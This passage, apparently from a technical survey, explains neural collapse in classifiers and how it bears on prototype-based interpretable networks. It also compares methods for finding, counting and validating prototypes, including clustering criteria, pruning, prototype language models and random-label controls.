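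In *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026) use a simpler ratio, the total variance within classes divided by the total variance between them. They chose it because it takes little computation and is numerically stable, but it also includes variance in every direction. In the example, it equals 0.5. By this measure, collapse depends on the layer, because the ratio tended to rise in early layers and fall in late ones during training. This pattern appeared across several types of network and image collections, including the bird photographs.

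### The even arrangement of class means

The angle between class means follows from a short calculation. Measure each of the C means from their common average, so that together they sum to zero. If all have length r and every pair has the same cosine c, the squared length of their sum is

C r² + C(C - 1) r² c = 0

which gives c = -1/(C - 1). With three classes the cosine is -1/2 and the angle 120 degrees, as between lines from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners. With ten classes it is -1/9, or about 96 degrees, and with the 200 bird species it is about 90.3 degrees. No arrangement can do better for every pair at once, because a smaller c would make the squared length of the sum negative. Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame.

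This arrangement is the same whatever the classes are. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, includes cats, dogs and trucks, and in the ideal arrangement the cat mean is as far from the dog mean as from the truck mean. So you can't tell from the positions of fully collapsed class means which classes resemble each other. In the large vision model that Avidan and colleagues studied, the errors came from members of a class that had shifted towards particular other classes, and neural collapse removes this kind of variation.

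### One centre per class

Once the class means are evenly arranged and the final layer's weights line up with them, the linear layer, with suitable constants, becomes a nearest-centre classifier, giving its highest score to the class with the nearest mean. The means are all equally far from their common average, so their lengths measured from that point don't affect the comparison. This is the earlier equivalence between nearest-prototype rules and linear layers, with the class means as the prototypes.

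Papyan and colleagues prove that the last two of the four changes follow from the first two. If the variation within classes is zero and the means are evenly arranged, the best final layer has weights proportional to the means. They show this for both squared-error and cross-entropy training. On test images, too, the networks' predictions differed from those of the nearest-centre rule less and less often as training went on.

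A collapsed classifier therefore works like a prototype classifier with one prototype per class, but it is hard to choose an image to represent each prototype. If all the training 6s share one vector, they are all equally close to the prototype, and any of them could represent it. In a real network, their vectors would still differ slightly, so one 6 would be closest. But these differences would hardly affect the classifier's decision, so choosing that 6 over the others would be close to arbitrary.

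### Why merging a class doesn't raise the loss

E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the emergence of simplex symmetry in the final and penultimate layers*, explain the collapse with an idealised model, in which features are free variables that training can place anywhere. If sᵢ is the score of class i and j is the correct class, the cross-entropy for one image is

log(Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)) - s_j

This function is convex in the scores, so its value at an average is never higher than the average of its values. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and for two images of the same class, the correct class leads by 1 point on one and 3 on the other. The losses are 0.313 and 0.049, which average 0.181. If the correct class led by the average of 2 points on both images, each loss would be 0.127.

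Because the final layer is linear, the mean of several feature vectors produces the mean of their scores. Replacing every vector in a class with the class mean therefore cannot raise the loss. This is true for each class in turn, so at least one optimal arrangement has a single point per class.

However, merging a class's points does not always lower the cross-entropy. If the final layer in the example compares only vertical positions, both subgroups of class A already receive the same scores, so merging them at (0, 0) leaves the cross-entropy unchanged. E and Wojtowytsch need a limit on the length of the vectors to show that the features collapse as well as the scores. Only one vector is the shortest among those that produce the same scores, so if length is penalized, moving the whole class to that vector reduces the penalty. In the example, the subgroups have squared length 1 and the merged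 point has squared length 0.

The limit is also necessary because, without it, a network that classifies everything correctly can keep lowering its loss by multiplying all its scores by a larger number, so no best arrangement exists. E and Wojtowytsch prove that when both the features and the final layer are limited, the best arrangement is one point per class, evenly spaced. Ordinary training has no hard limit on the features. It usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which restrains the features only indirectly. Cross-entropy alone may therefore do little to merge two subgroups that already get the same scores.

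### What the idealised argument leaves out

The main omission from this kind of model is the inputs. The review *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) describes the model's features as disconnected from all earlier layers and from the input itself. The proof would hold equally well if the images were noise or the labels were shuffled. A network whose classes have collapsed has therefore done what the loss favours, whether or not the classes are real categories. For the same reason, the proof can't be used to predict which differences within a class a real encoder would erase first, or which would be hard to erase.

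E and Wojtowytsch defend the simplification by arguing that large networks can fit even random labels, so they can presumably place their features almost freely. But their proof identifies the best arrangement and does not show that training reaches it. In one of their examples where it doesn't, the inputs are three points on a line, with those at -1 and 1 in one class and the one at 0 in another, and the network has only three neurons. After training by gradient descent, the network gives the outer points the same score only if the point at 1 is exactly twice as common as the point at -1. The three scores depend on shared weights, so training cannot adjust them separately, as it could if they were free variables.

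### From one centre to coinciding prototypes

In March 2026, Jia and colleagues extended the argument to networks with several prototypes per class. Their reasoning goes as follows:

1. Late in training, cross-entropy removes the variation within a class, so every patch vector from every image of the class approaches the class mean.
2. Prototypes score well by matching patches of their class, and now all of those patches are in the same place.
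3. All the prototypes of the class therefore move to the class mean and become copies of each other.

They call this outcome a "geometric inevitability". This is why they expect penalties for similar prototypes to fail.

Their remedy, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), uses the right-angle rule described earlier. Each update first moves the prototypes and then restores the right angles between them, so no two prototypes can coincide. A class starts with ten prototypes. For each one, the network finds the patch that has the largest squared dot product with it, multiplies that squared dot product by a learned weight and adds the result to the class score. A penalty on the sum of the weights can push some of them to exactly zero, which switches off their prototypes.

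Jia and colleagues removed components one at a time to see which ones matter, including the two terms that favour compact image regions with little overlap. The consistency score measures how reliably a prototype marks the same part from image to image.

| Version | Birds: accuracy | Birds: consistency | Cars: accuracy | Cars: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AMP | 88.4 | 76.8 | 92.0 | 50.2 |
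| Without the right-angle rule | 85.2 | 65.0 | 90.2 | 41.2 |
| Without the learned weights | 87.9 | 75.8 | 91.8 | 48.7 |
| Without the term for compact regions | 87.0 | 73.2 | 91.1 | 46.2 |
| Without the term against overlap | 88.1 | 74.6 | 91.6 | 49.0 |

Removing the right-angle rule hurt results the most on both collections. On the bird photographs, accuracy fell by 3.2 points and consistency by 11.8, far more than the margins Jia and colleagues report for the full model (0.3 and 1.8).

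### Whole images and single patches

The argument is weakest in the step from images to patches. Papyan and colleagues measured one vector per image, but a part-prototype network compares prototypes with many patch vectors per image. Even in an ordinary network that averages its patches, the averages for a class can collapse to a single point while the patches stay apart. Suppose that every image of a class has two patches, a head at (1, 1) and a wing at (-1, 1). Every image has the average (0, 1), so the averages don't vary within the class. The head and wing are still two units apart, and there could be a prototype at each.

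ProtoPNet passes only the best similarity score for each prototype to its final layer, instead of averaging its patches. These scores therefore correspond to the last-layer features in an ordinary classifier, and the convexity argument applies to them. If they collapsed, every photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow would receive the same list of scores, perhaps 3.95 for the head prototype and 3.5 for the wing prototype. The class could still have ten quite different prototypes, as long as every sparrow shows the same ten parts.

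If all patches reached the class mean exactly, AMP could not stop a class from shrinking to one prototype, because it constrains the prototypes but leaves the encoder free to collapse the patches. If a bird's head, its wing and the branch under it all had the same vector μ, no set of prototypes could tell them apart. For a given total of learned weights, the class score would be highest with one prototype pointing along μ and carrying all the weight, and the penalty would be lower with the rest switched off. Each class would then have one prototype, but Jia and colleagues report that most bird images activate three, which suggests that the patches had kept some of their differences.

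### Measured or inferred?

Jia and colleagues do not measure the collapse they set out to prevent. For the older networks in their comparison, they report accuracy and several scores for explanation quality, but not how much patch vectors vary within a class, how similar a class's prototypes are, or how many directions the prototypes cover. They also do not report whether the networks reached the late phase of training in which Papyan and colleagues observed neural collapse.

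The ablation shows that the right-angle rule helps, but not why. The rule fixes the lengths of the prototypes as well as their angles, so removing it may change both. A version with prototypes of length 1 at any angle would separate the two effects. The unconstrained version also beat ProtoPNet, with 85.2% accuracy and a consistency of 65.0 against 84.0% and 56.0 in the same comparison. A more direct test would track the variation among patches and the angles between prototypes throughout training. If Jia and colleagues are right, the prototypes should converge as the patches do.

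Redundant prototypes do exist. Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, measured them in a ProtoPNet trained on the bird photographs, using annotations of 15 body parts. Their diversity score is 1 minus the average of two faults: the overlap between prototypes that mark the same part, and how unevenly prototypes are spread over the parts. ProtoPNet scored 0.152, and since neither fault can exceed 1, both must have been at least about 0.7.

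But Jia and colleagues' equation predicts identical prototypes, which would all respond to the same place. Lin and Wright found that, for the American goldfinch, five of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes responded to the background and two or three to the wing (the paper gives both numbers). They blame the training objective, which rewards prototypes for picking out useful features but has no term that makes them pick out different ones, and they do not invoke neural collapse. Their explanation fits the earlier finding that the cluster loss does little to keep several prototypes apart.

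Prototypes also become redundant in models trained without class labels, which have no labelled classes to collapse. Arteaga and colleagues studied DINOv2, a self-supervised model with separate prototypes for whole images and patches. By their measure, 98% of the whole-image prototypes were redundant, but only 15.9% of the patch prototypes were. In CAPI, another self-supervised model, only one of 16,384 prototypes was redundant. The researchers attribute the redundancy to the joint training of encoder and prototypes described earlier. Prototypes can therefore become redundant without neural collapse, though it may still be a cause in labelled classifiers. The difference between DINOv2's two sets is another reason not to assume that findings about whole-image vectors apply to patches.

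### Distinct directions and distinct meanings

Even if the right-angle rule keeps prototypes from coinciding, it may not give them different meanings, because the vectors for two real parts need not be at right angles. Suppose the vectors for a bird's wing and tail, which often share colours and texture, are 60 degrees apart. Two prototypes at right angles cannot match both exactly. If they split the error evenly, each is 15 degrees off. Classification need not suffer, because the two prototypes together still cover the plane that contains both parts. As discussed earlier, Jia and colleagues' basic score doesn't change when the prototypes rotate within that plane, so it doesn't steer training towards the pair closest to the wing and tail.

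Conversely, prototypes at right angles can respond to the same part. A head's colour, outline and texture, for example, could occupy different directions in the latent space. Carretero and colleagues fix their prototypes at right angles, but still rely on competition for locations to keep them from overlapping in the image.

Jia and colleagues' ablation supports this. With the right-angle rule in place, removing the term that favors compact regions lowered consistency on the bird photographs by 3.6 points, and removing the term that discourages overlap lowered it by 2.2. Both terms act on the image, where a reader looks for parts. The right-angle rule guarantees only that the prototypes' directions differ, so any difference in meaning has to come from the data or from terms like these.

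### When collapse is only partial

Real networks do not reach the limit of exact collapse. *Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measured how close ordinary cross-entropy training comes on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. It used effective rank, an estimate of the number of directions in which a set of vectors varies. On the training images, the class means had an effective rank of 8.6 on CIFAR-10, close to the ideal of 9, but only 57.1 on CIFAR-100, where the ideal is 99. Within classes, the effective rank was 22.5 on CIFAR-10 and 96.4 on CIFAR-100, where complete collapse would give 0.

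Effective rank depends on the number of directions in which vectors of a class vary, not on the amount of variation, so shrinking every deviation from the class mean a thousandfold would leave it unchanged. A second measure, based on squared distances between vectors of the same class, does reflect the amount. It was 0.69 on CIFAR-10 and 1.05 on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy, but 0.16 and 0.06 with NONL, a loss that Koromilas and colleagues designed to bring about neural collapse. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly differed between the two losses (94.6% and 94.9%), so tightly collapsed classes were not necessary for the network to classify well.

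Koromilas and colleagues attribute the shortfall to rescaling. A network can shrink its final-layer weights and enlarge its features by the same factor. This leaves its scores unchanged but lowers the penalty on the weights, so the total loss can fall without any class becoming tighter.

Pushing a network towards collapse does not necessarily destroy finer detail. Koromilas and colleagues froze encoders trained on another task and fitted a linear classifier to tell car models apart. The features from NONL gave 38.1% accuracy, compared with 25.9% for cross-entropy. But a method that fixes the final layer in the even arrangement from the start gave only 9.8%, so the result depends heavily on how training produces the geometry. (Subclass structure can also survive collapse in the small remaining differences, which researchers can test for directly.)

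Test images collapse towards their class means less than training images do. If every test image landed on its class mean, a nearest-centre classifier would make no mistakes, but the VGG network that Papyan and colleagues trained on ImageNet classified only 50.1% of test images correctly. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 showed collapse on the training images but not on the test images, and concludes that neural collapse is mainly a fact about optimisation.

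*On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) proves that collapse on the training images should carry over to new images of the same classes if the training set is large enough. CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images per class, was apparently too small for this to happen in that ResNet18. The bird collection has only about 59 photographs per species, including the test images. So even if a species' training photographs had nearly identical vectors, the vectors of new photographs could still vary a good deal.

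Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) describe an extreme case in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*. They trained networks on a series of tasks while replaying a few stored images from earlier tasks. The stored images collapsed, and the final layer separated them perfectly but often misclassified other images from the same classes. A new linear layer, trained on the same features with more of the old data, did much better. So the classes were still separable, but the few collapsed examples poorly represented where each class lay as a whole. A prototype computed from a few collapsed training images could mislead in the same way.

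Spacing C class means evenly also requires at least C - 1 dimensions. This is easy for ten digits but not for a language model, where each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is a class. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, trained small language models on simple children's stories containing 29,233 different tokens. The models' vectors had between 64 and 1,024 dimensions, so the means could not be exactly evenly spaced.

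Ambiguous text also prevents complete collapse. More than half of the text sequences open with "Once upon a time", and about three-quarters of those continue with a comma. The model gives identical openings the same vector, whichever token follows. That vector therefore belongs to several token classes and cannot lie at the mean of each unless the means coincide.

Language models still came closer to collapse in some respects as they grew larger and trained longer. Variation within the token classes fell, the class means spread more evenly, and the nearest-mean rule agreed more often with the models' predictions. But unlike in the image classifiers, the final layer's weights did not come to line up with the class means. The average vector for a token may therefore predict much of what a language model does, but it cannot replace the weights the model uses to score that token.

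## How prototypes are found and counted

Most prototype methods return as many prototypes as the designer asked for, whether or not the class has collapsed, so ten prototypes don't show that a class has ten distinct subgroups or parts. The number also means different things in different models. In a model whose prototypes represent parts, a class without subgroups may still need several prototypes, such as one for a head and one for a wing.

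Researchers find prototypes in four main ways, which differ in when someone sets the number and how far training can change it.

### Learning a fixed number with the network

In ProtoPNet, the standard example, the designer chooses the number of prototypes per class before training. Chen and colleagues chose ten for each of the 200 bird species. Unless someone prunes the result, the number stays the same through all three training stages described earlier. Elhadri and colleagues argue that a fixed number per class produces many redundant prototypes, because some parts distinguish groups of classes rather than single classes. If 20 species have a red breast, for example, each needs its own red-breast prototype.

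### Clustering a trained network's vectors

KMEx, the method of Gautam and colleagues, leaves the encoder unchanged and then clusters each class's vectors with k-means. This algorithm places L centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. A new image gets the class of the nearest centre.

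Gautam and colleagues used 20 centres per class for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs they sorted into male and female, and five per class for six other collections. Accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the original network's.

Since the encoder no longer changes, KMEx can't merge subgroups the way joint training can. But k-means divides any set of vectors into L parts, whether or not the vectors form separate groups. If the 6s vary smoothly from thin to fat, five centres will still produce five pictures that look like distinct types.

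Gautam and colleagues also counted "ghosted" prototypes, those that are not the nearest prototype to any training image. In a whole-image version of ProtoPNet, 61% of the prototypes were ghosted on MNIST and about 70% on CelebA. KMEx had none, which is almost guaranteed because each of its prototypes is the mean of the vectors assigned to it. A ghosted prototype can still affect ProtoPNet's output, because the final layer adds up the scores of all the prototypes, but it has no effect in KMEx, which uses only the nearest one.

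### Fitting a mixture

Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoGMVAE*, model the latent vectors as a mixture of K bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, called components. The centre of each component is a prototype. A forward pass has four steps:

1. The encoder gives the image K probabilities, one for each component.
2. It also gives the image a position in the latent space, with some random blur.
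3. A decoder redraws the image from that position.
4. A linear layer predicts the class from the K probabilities alone.

The loss combines the cross-entropy, the reconstruction error and a penalty for positions that fit the mixture badly, and all parts train together. The decoder can turn the centre of any component into a picture. Components aren't assigned to classes in advance, but the weights of the linear layer show which class each one ended up with.

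To test directly for subclass structure, they labelled the MNIST digits only as odd or even, made some digits rarer than others, and allowed 20 components. The resulting prototypes included all ten digits, although the labels never distinguished a 3 from a 7. This is good evidence that prototypes can capture groups that the labels leave out. However, as in Li and colleagues' network, training with a decoder favoured encodings that kept the digits apart. ProtoVAE, an earlier model that also has a decoder, did much worse. Most of its prototypes decoded into abstract shapes, and a few attracted nearly all the test images.

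A mixture can also divide its components unequally between classes, although someone still has to choose the total number. FashionMNIST contains equal numbers of images of ten kinds of clothing and accessories. With 100 components, an even split would give each class ten, but trousers, which vary little, received six.

### Starting with many and pruning

*PIP-Net*, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, begins with a toy case. Clip-art pictures show two children who are happy if there is a sun or a dog in the scene and sad if there is neither, so the two classes are "sun or dog" and "not (sun or dog)". A person would expect separate prototypes for the sun and the dog. But a model that pulls images of the same class towards the same prototypes could learn a single prototype that responds to both, especially if its training also favours having few prototypes. The model could classify every picture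 correctly, but an explanation that showed the prototype as a sun would be wrong whenever a dog had triggered it.

Nauta and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the risk. It is the same merging as in the earlier example of a class with two subgroups. PIP-Net is designed to prevent it by forming prototypes before it uses any labels:

1. Each channel of the encoder's last layer is a possible prototype. There are 768 in one encoder they use (ConvNeXt) and 2,048 in another (ResNet). At every patch, a softmax makes the channel values sum to 1, which favours assigning the patch to a single prototype.
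2. The network first trains without labels on pairs of altered copies of an image. For each patch, the loss is minus the logarithm of the dot product between its two lists of channel values, which is 0 only if both copies assign the patch entirely to the same prototype. A second penalty applies to prototypes that are absent from a whole batch, so the network can't succeed by assigning every patch to one prototype.
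3. Training then adds the labels. The highest value of each prototype over all patches is its presence score, and a class's score is a sum of presence scores with weights of zero or more. During training, the network uses log(s² + 1) in place of the class score s. This reduces the benefit of large weights, and many weights fall to zero.
4. A prototype drops out if its weights for all classes are zero.

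Step 2 never pulls a sun towards a dog, because one is never an altered copy of the other. Training on the labels in step 3 also adjusts the encoder, so the two could still merge, but they start out apart.

The designer therefore sets only an upper limit on the number of prototypes. The table shows how many prototypes kept at least one non-zero weight, and how many were present in a typical image and relevant to some class. All figures are averages over three training runs.

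| Images | Encoder | Upper limit | Kept | Present per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ConvNeXt | 768 | 495 | 10 | 84.3% |
| Birds | ResNet | 2,048 | 731 | 12 | 82.0% |
| Cars | ConvNeXt | 768 | 515 | 9 | 88.2% |
| Cars | ResNet | 2,048 | 669 | 11 | 86.5% |
| Cats and dogs | ConvNeXt | 768 | 172 | 4 | 92.0% |
| Cats and dogs | ResNet | 2,048 | 346 | 8 | 88.5% |

The number of prototypes kept for the birds depends on the network as well as on the photographs. With ConvNeXt, it was about 495 and hardly changed between runs (the standard deviation was 6), but with the other encoder it rose to 731. The consistency between ConvNeXt runs therefore doesn't show that the photographs contain about 495 useful parts.

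ResNet's larger set of prototypes was less consistent. Nauta and colleagues took the ten training patches that best matched each prototype and checked how often they showed the same body part. The average was 92% with ConvNeXt and 63% with ResNet. They tentatively attribute ResNet's lower figure in part to its larger number of prototypes. In their comparison with older models on the birds, ProtoPNet reached 79.2% accuracy with 2,000 prototypes, while ProtoPool, which lets species share prototypes, reached 85.5% with 202.

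### Allotted, active and distinct prototypes

There are three ways to count a model's prototypes. The allotted number is how many the design provides. The active number is how many affect the output, for one image or across the whole dataset. The distinct number is how many differ from one another.

PIP-Net with ConvNeXt allots 768 prototypes for the birds, of which 495 are active in at least one image. A typical image activates ten, and four of those count towards the predicted species. Nauta and colleagues ignore presence scores of 0.1 or less, so the number per image depends on that cut-off. Adaptive Manifold Prototypes allots ten prototypes per class, and a typical bird image activates three or four of them.

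Neither number reveals duplicates, since ten identical prototypes could all be active. One way to estimate the distinct number is the participation ratio. For n prototypes of length 1, write the cosine similarity of each pair in an n by n table, including each prototype's similarity of 1 with itself. The participation ratio is n² divided by the sum of the squares of all the entries. (Equivalently, it is the squared sum of the table's eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares.) If every pair of different prototypes has the same cosine c, this simplifies to

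n/(1 + (n - 1)c²)

For ten prototypes with a pairwise cosine of 0.98, the ratio is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.98²), or about 1.04, so the ten are effectively one prototype. At a cosine of 0.5, the ratio is about 3.1, and at 0 it is 10.

This effective number is useful for detecting collapse, but it has three weaknesses:

- It ignores signs, because it squares the cosines. The correct prototypes for class A's subgroups in the earlier example point in opposite directions, but the ratio counts them as one.
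- It can't exceed the number of dimensions. Ten prototypes spaced evenly around a circle point in ten different directions, but their ratio is 2.
- It depends on where the origin is. Prototypes at (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a ratio of 2. Adding 10 to every coordinate in the latent space leaves all distances unchanged, and therefore all the predictions of a distance-based classifier, but the ratio falls to almost 1.

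Counting locations avoids the first two problems. Arteaga and colleagues did something similar by treating prototypes within about 13 degrees of each other as one, but the count depends on the chosen angle.

Gautam and colleagues use a different diversity score, based on the entropy of the similarities between prototypes. It runs from 0 (diverse) to 1 (all alike) and uses each model's own similarity function. KMEx defines similarity as minus the distance, so its score depends on the scale of the latent space. Two prototypes 0.1 apart score 0.998, but multiplying all coordinates by 100 lowers the score to below 0.001 without changing which prototype is nearest to each image. The score also worsened, from 0.172 to 0.335, when Gautam and colleagues replaced ProtoPNet's MNIST prototypes with k-means centres from the same latent space, although they describe the new pictures as drastically more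 diverse.

Prototypes that differ as vectors may still respond to the same thing. OPAL's five prototypes per class always have a participation ratio of 5, but without competition they peaked at only about two places in a bird image.

### Why accuracy can't settle the number

Trying several numbers of prototypes and keeping the most accurate model is a poor way to choose the number, because one prototype per class can be enough for high accuracy. In a collapsed class, further prototypes add almost nothing.

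Gautam and colleagues varied the number of centres per class in KMEx, starting from one, and found that accuracy stayed about the same. Blanchard and colleagues report that ProtoGMVAE's accuracy on FashionMNIST was 91.5% with 20 components, 91.3% with 50, 91.6% with 100 and 91.5% with 150.

Carretero and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect when they trained OPAL with 1, 3, 5 and 10 prototypes per class on five image collections. With one prototype per class, accuracy averaged 1.04 points below that of an ordinary network with the same encoder, and it averaged 1.25 points above that network across the settings with 3, 5 and 10. On most collections, accuracy peaked at a moderate number of prototypes, and they recommend five per class.

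These results don't show that a bird species has five parts or several subgroups. OPAL takes the evidence for each prototype from a single patch, so with one prototype per class it must recognise a species from one patch. Its slightly lower accuracy suggests that one patch is often nearly enough. With ten prototypes per class, some drifted to the background, which suggests that the network had run out of useful parts. This drift is probably more informative than the accuracy.

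Coverage of known attributes could also guide the choice of how many prototypes to use, but it tends to favour larger numbers. CelebA records 40 yes-or-no attributes for each photograph. Gautam and colleagues represented each prototype by its nearest training photograph and counted how many attributes appeared in the set. For KMEx, the count rose with the number of prototypes, while ProtoPNet's count stayed at 32 with 12 or more prototypes. But a larger set of randomly chosen photographs would also show more attributes, so a rising count doesn't mean that the added prototypes represent real groups.

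Elhadri and colleagues conclude in their review that it "remains unknown how to determine the optimal number of prototypes". They say that pooling, pruning and similar methods reduce redundancy but do not identify the right number. A small set is easier for people to read, while a large one can include more meaningful prototypes.

### Criteria based on the vectors

Statisticians have criteria for choosing the number of clusters in unlabeled data, and these can be applied to the latent vectors of a single class. The criteria work best when the class consists of a few compact, well-separated groups, and are much less reliable if it has collapsed or forms a continuum, such as 6s that vary smoothly from upright to slanted.

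For each vector, the silhouette score compares a, its average distance to the other members of its cluster, with b, its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The vector's score is (b - a)/max(a, b), and the clustering with the highest average score is chosen. Because b requires a second cluster, this method can never select a single prototype. The score can also be high where there are no groups. If many vectors are spread evenly along a line and k-means cuts the line in half, the average score is about 0.63, which is above the 0.5 that a common rule of thumb treats as the threshold for reasonable evidence of structure.

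If collapse shrinks the distances within a class a thousandfold, a and b shrink by the same factor and the score doesn't change. A high score in a nearly collapsed class may therefore come from differences too small to affect the classifier. If the collapse is complete, a and b are both 0 and the score is undefined.

The gap statistic, a method for choosing the number of clusters, can give an answer of one. For each number of clusters, it compares log W, where W is the total squared distance between the vectors and their cluster centres, with the average log W for points scattered uniformly at random over a box the same size as the data. The gap is that average minus the data's log W. The usual rule is to choose the smallest number of clusters for which adding one more doesn't raise the gap by more than the sampling error.

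The gap statistic's result on a continuum depends on the continuum's shape. Suppose a class forms a thin arc in a plane. Doubling the number of clusters reduces W to about a quarter on the arc, but only to about half in the box. The gap therefore grows by about log 2 with each doubling until the clusters are as short as the arc is thick, and the rule could report dozens of groups in a class that has none. In a nearly collapsed class, the box shrinks along with the data, so the gap statistic, like the silhouette score, does not depend on scale.

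Held-out likelihood suits mixture models. The researcher fits mixtures with different numbers of components to some of the vectors and chooses the one that assigns the highest probability density to the rest. This method can select a single component, but a mixture needs many Gaussians to approximate a curved continuum, and with more data the method will usually select more of them. In a related result, ProtoGMVAE's reconstruction error kept falling, from 16.5 to 15.2, as the number of components rose from 20 to 150, while its accuracy stayed flat.

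Likelihoods also can't be compared between encoders that compress their classes by different amounts. In a latent space with 40 dimensions, shrinking all distances tenfold raises the log density of every vector by 40 log 10, or about 92, even though the structure is unchanged. The held-out vectors should come from images that the encoder didn't train on. Vectors from training images tend to be more collapsed than those from new images, so a mixture fitted and tested on them could miss variation among new images.

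One way to test whether a division is arbitrary is to repeat the procedure with different random seeds and check whether the same pairs of images share a prototype each time. This tests the whole method if the encoder is retrained for each run, but only k-means if just the clustering is repeated. If a class has collapsed, two prototypes will probably split the leftover noise differently in each new encoder. One prototype per class always gives perfect agreement, so choosing the number of prototypes by agreement alone would favour the smallest number.

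Clustering runs can also agree perfectly when the data form a continuum. If the vectors fill a long, thin rectangle evenly, k-means with two centres will cut it across the middle every time. The division is reproducible even though there is no gap in the data at the cut. Agreement in the number of prototypes is even weaker evidence, since two runs of PIP-Net could each keep 495 prototypes and have few of them in common.

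### Fixed numbers in language models

Recent language models with prototype layers also fix the number of prototypes in advance. In a standard language model, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention with prototypes. Each prototype in the paper's model, ProtoT, controls a channel. Tokens whose vectors match the prototype write information into the channel, and later tokens read it.

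Yordanov and colleagues use 32 prototypes per layer in all their main models. They chose this number because each additional prototype requires more computation, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved little beyond 32. But the best number seems to depend on the length of the text. With passages of 2,048 tokens, doubling the number to 64 reduced perplexity from 83.0 to 76.1.

A single prototype can combine several unrelated themes, so 32 prototypes do not correspond to 32 concepts. Yordanov and colleagues gave another language model, GPT-5.1, the ten text sequences that most strongly activated each prototype and asked it to count the unrelated themes. It counted an average of 3.86 per prototype. Many of these prototypes may therefore resemble the one that merges the sun and the dog.

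The researchers also compared three training runs with different seeds and found, in each, a prototype that responded most strongly to text about COVID-19. But the large model has 12 layers and so 384 prototypes, which makes it easier to find one for any common topic. The three prototypes also played different roles in the computation. When the researchers blocked writing to the prototype's channel in a sentence about the World Health Organization, the probability of the word "COVID" fell by 1.7% of its original value in one model, stayed almost the same in another and rose by 13% in the third.

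In *PRISM*, Ley and Adebayo (2025) keep ordinary attention and add prototypes only at the end of the model. The model approximates the final vector at each position with a weighted sum of a few prototypes, and a residual holds the difference. Their largest model, with about 1.6 billion parameters, has 16,384 prototypes, which add 26 million parameters, or 1.7%. They also list the overhead for banks of 4,096, 8,192 and 32,768 prototypes. All four sizes are powers of two, which suggests that computing convenience influenced the choice.

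The participation ratio is also a limited measure of the large bank. PRISM's vectors have 1,600 dimensions, so the ratio can't exceed 1,600 even if all 16,384 prototypes are different. Ley and Adebayo describe an optional diversity loss, the average squared cosine between different prototypes. If this loss is q, the participation ratio of n prototypes is n/(1 + (n - 1)q), so training to reduce the loss directly raises the ratio. A high ratio after such training would show that the loss had worked, but it would not be independent evidence of thousands of patterns in the text.

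*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, describes experiments on simple children's stories. The experiments varied the number of prototypes, how many could be active at once and the strength of the clustering losses. These choices made the prototypes considerably more specific and closer to real examples, with little change in the cross-entropy. As with the image classifiers, the designers would have had little reason to prefer one setting to another based on prediction quality alone.

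## Controls with changed labels and random prototypes

A method that returns a preset number of prototypes will do so even when there is no meaningful structure to find. Controls test for this by deliberately removing the meaning, for example by giving the images random labels or replacing the learned prototypes with random vectors, and then repeating the analysis. If the clusters are still tight and the pictures still sharp, then tightness and sharpness were not evidence of meaning in the original network.

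Retraining with only the random seed changed is a weaker test. *Prototype-based Self-Supervised Multimodal Learning for PPG and Accelerometry Signals* (2025) trains prototypes on pulse and movement recordings. Its scatter plots look nearly identical across ten seeds, and it concludes that the encoder learned "a genuine latent structure, rather than artifacts of random initialization". The plots do rule out artifacts of random initialization, but they don't show that the structure is genuine, because a pattern imposed by the loss would also appear with every seed. The paper's purity scores are better evidence, since they show that the recordings nearest to a prototype tend to share an activity label that training never used. These scores still need a baseline, because if 80% of the recordings showed the same activity, randomly chosen prototypes would also score about 80%.

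### Random labels

In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) asked whether neural collapse, the shrinking of each class to a point late in training, depends on the images at all. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, so each of the ten new classes contained roughly 500 airplanes, 500 cats, 500 trucks and so on. They trained a ResNet18 and a simpler four-layer network on these labels, each at several widths.

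The wide networks memorised the random labels, and their classes collapsed towards evenly spaced means. The narrow networks made more training errors, and their classes collapsed less. So the degree of collapse depended on how well a network could fit its labels, whether or not the labels were meaningful.

A prototype for one of these randomly labelled classes would do very well by several of the usual standards. It would sit at the centre of a tight cluster, far from the other clusters, and projection would match it to a real photograph, perhaps of a truck, although nine-tenths of the class would be something else. The fault would show up only on new images, where accuracy has to be about 10% because random labels can't be predicted from the images. Good test accuracy therefore rules out classes as arbitrary as these, but not arbitrary divisions within a class.

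Zhu and colleagues also fill a gap left by E and Wojtowytsch, who had not shown that training reaches the collapsed arrangement. For a similar idealised model, Zhu and colleagues prove that if the latent space has more dimensions than there are classes, the only local minima are the collapsed arrangements. At any other point where the gradient is zero, the loss decreases in some direction.

Even the angles between classes can depend on a training setting. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) analyses training with squared error, where each label is a list of zeros with a single 1. The final layer adds a constant to each class score, and designers can penalise large constants. As this penalty grows, the angles between the class means, measured from the origin, change from those of the even arrangement to right angles. For ten classes, the angle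 falls from about 96 to 90 degrees, although the images are the same.

### Ten classes under five labels

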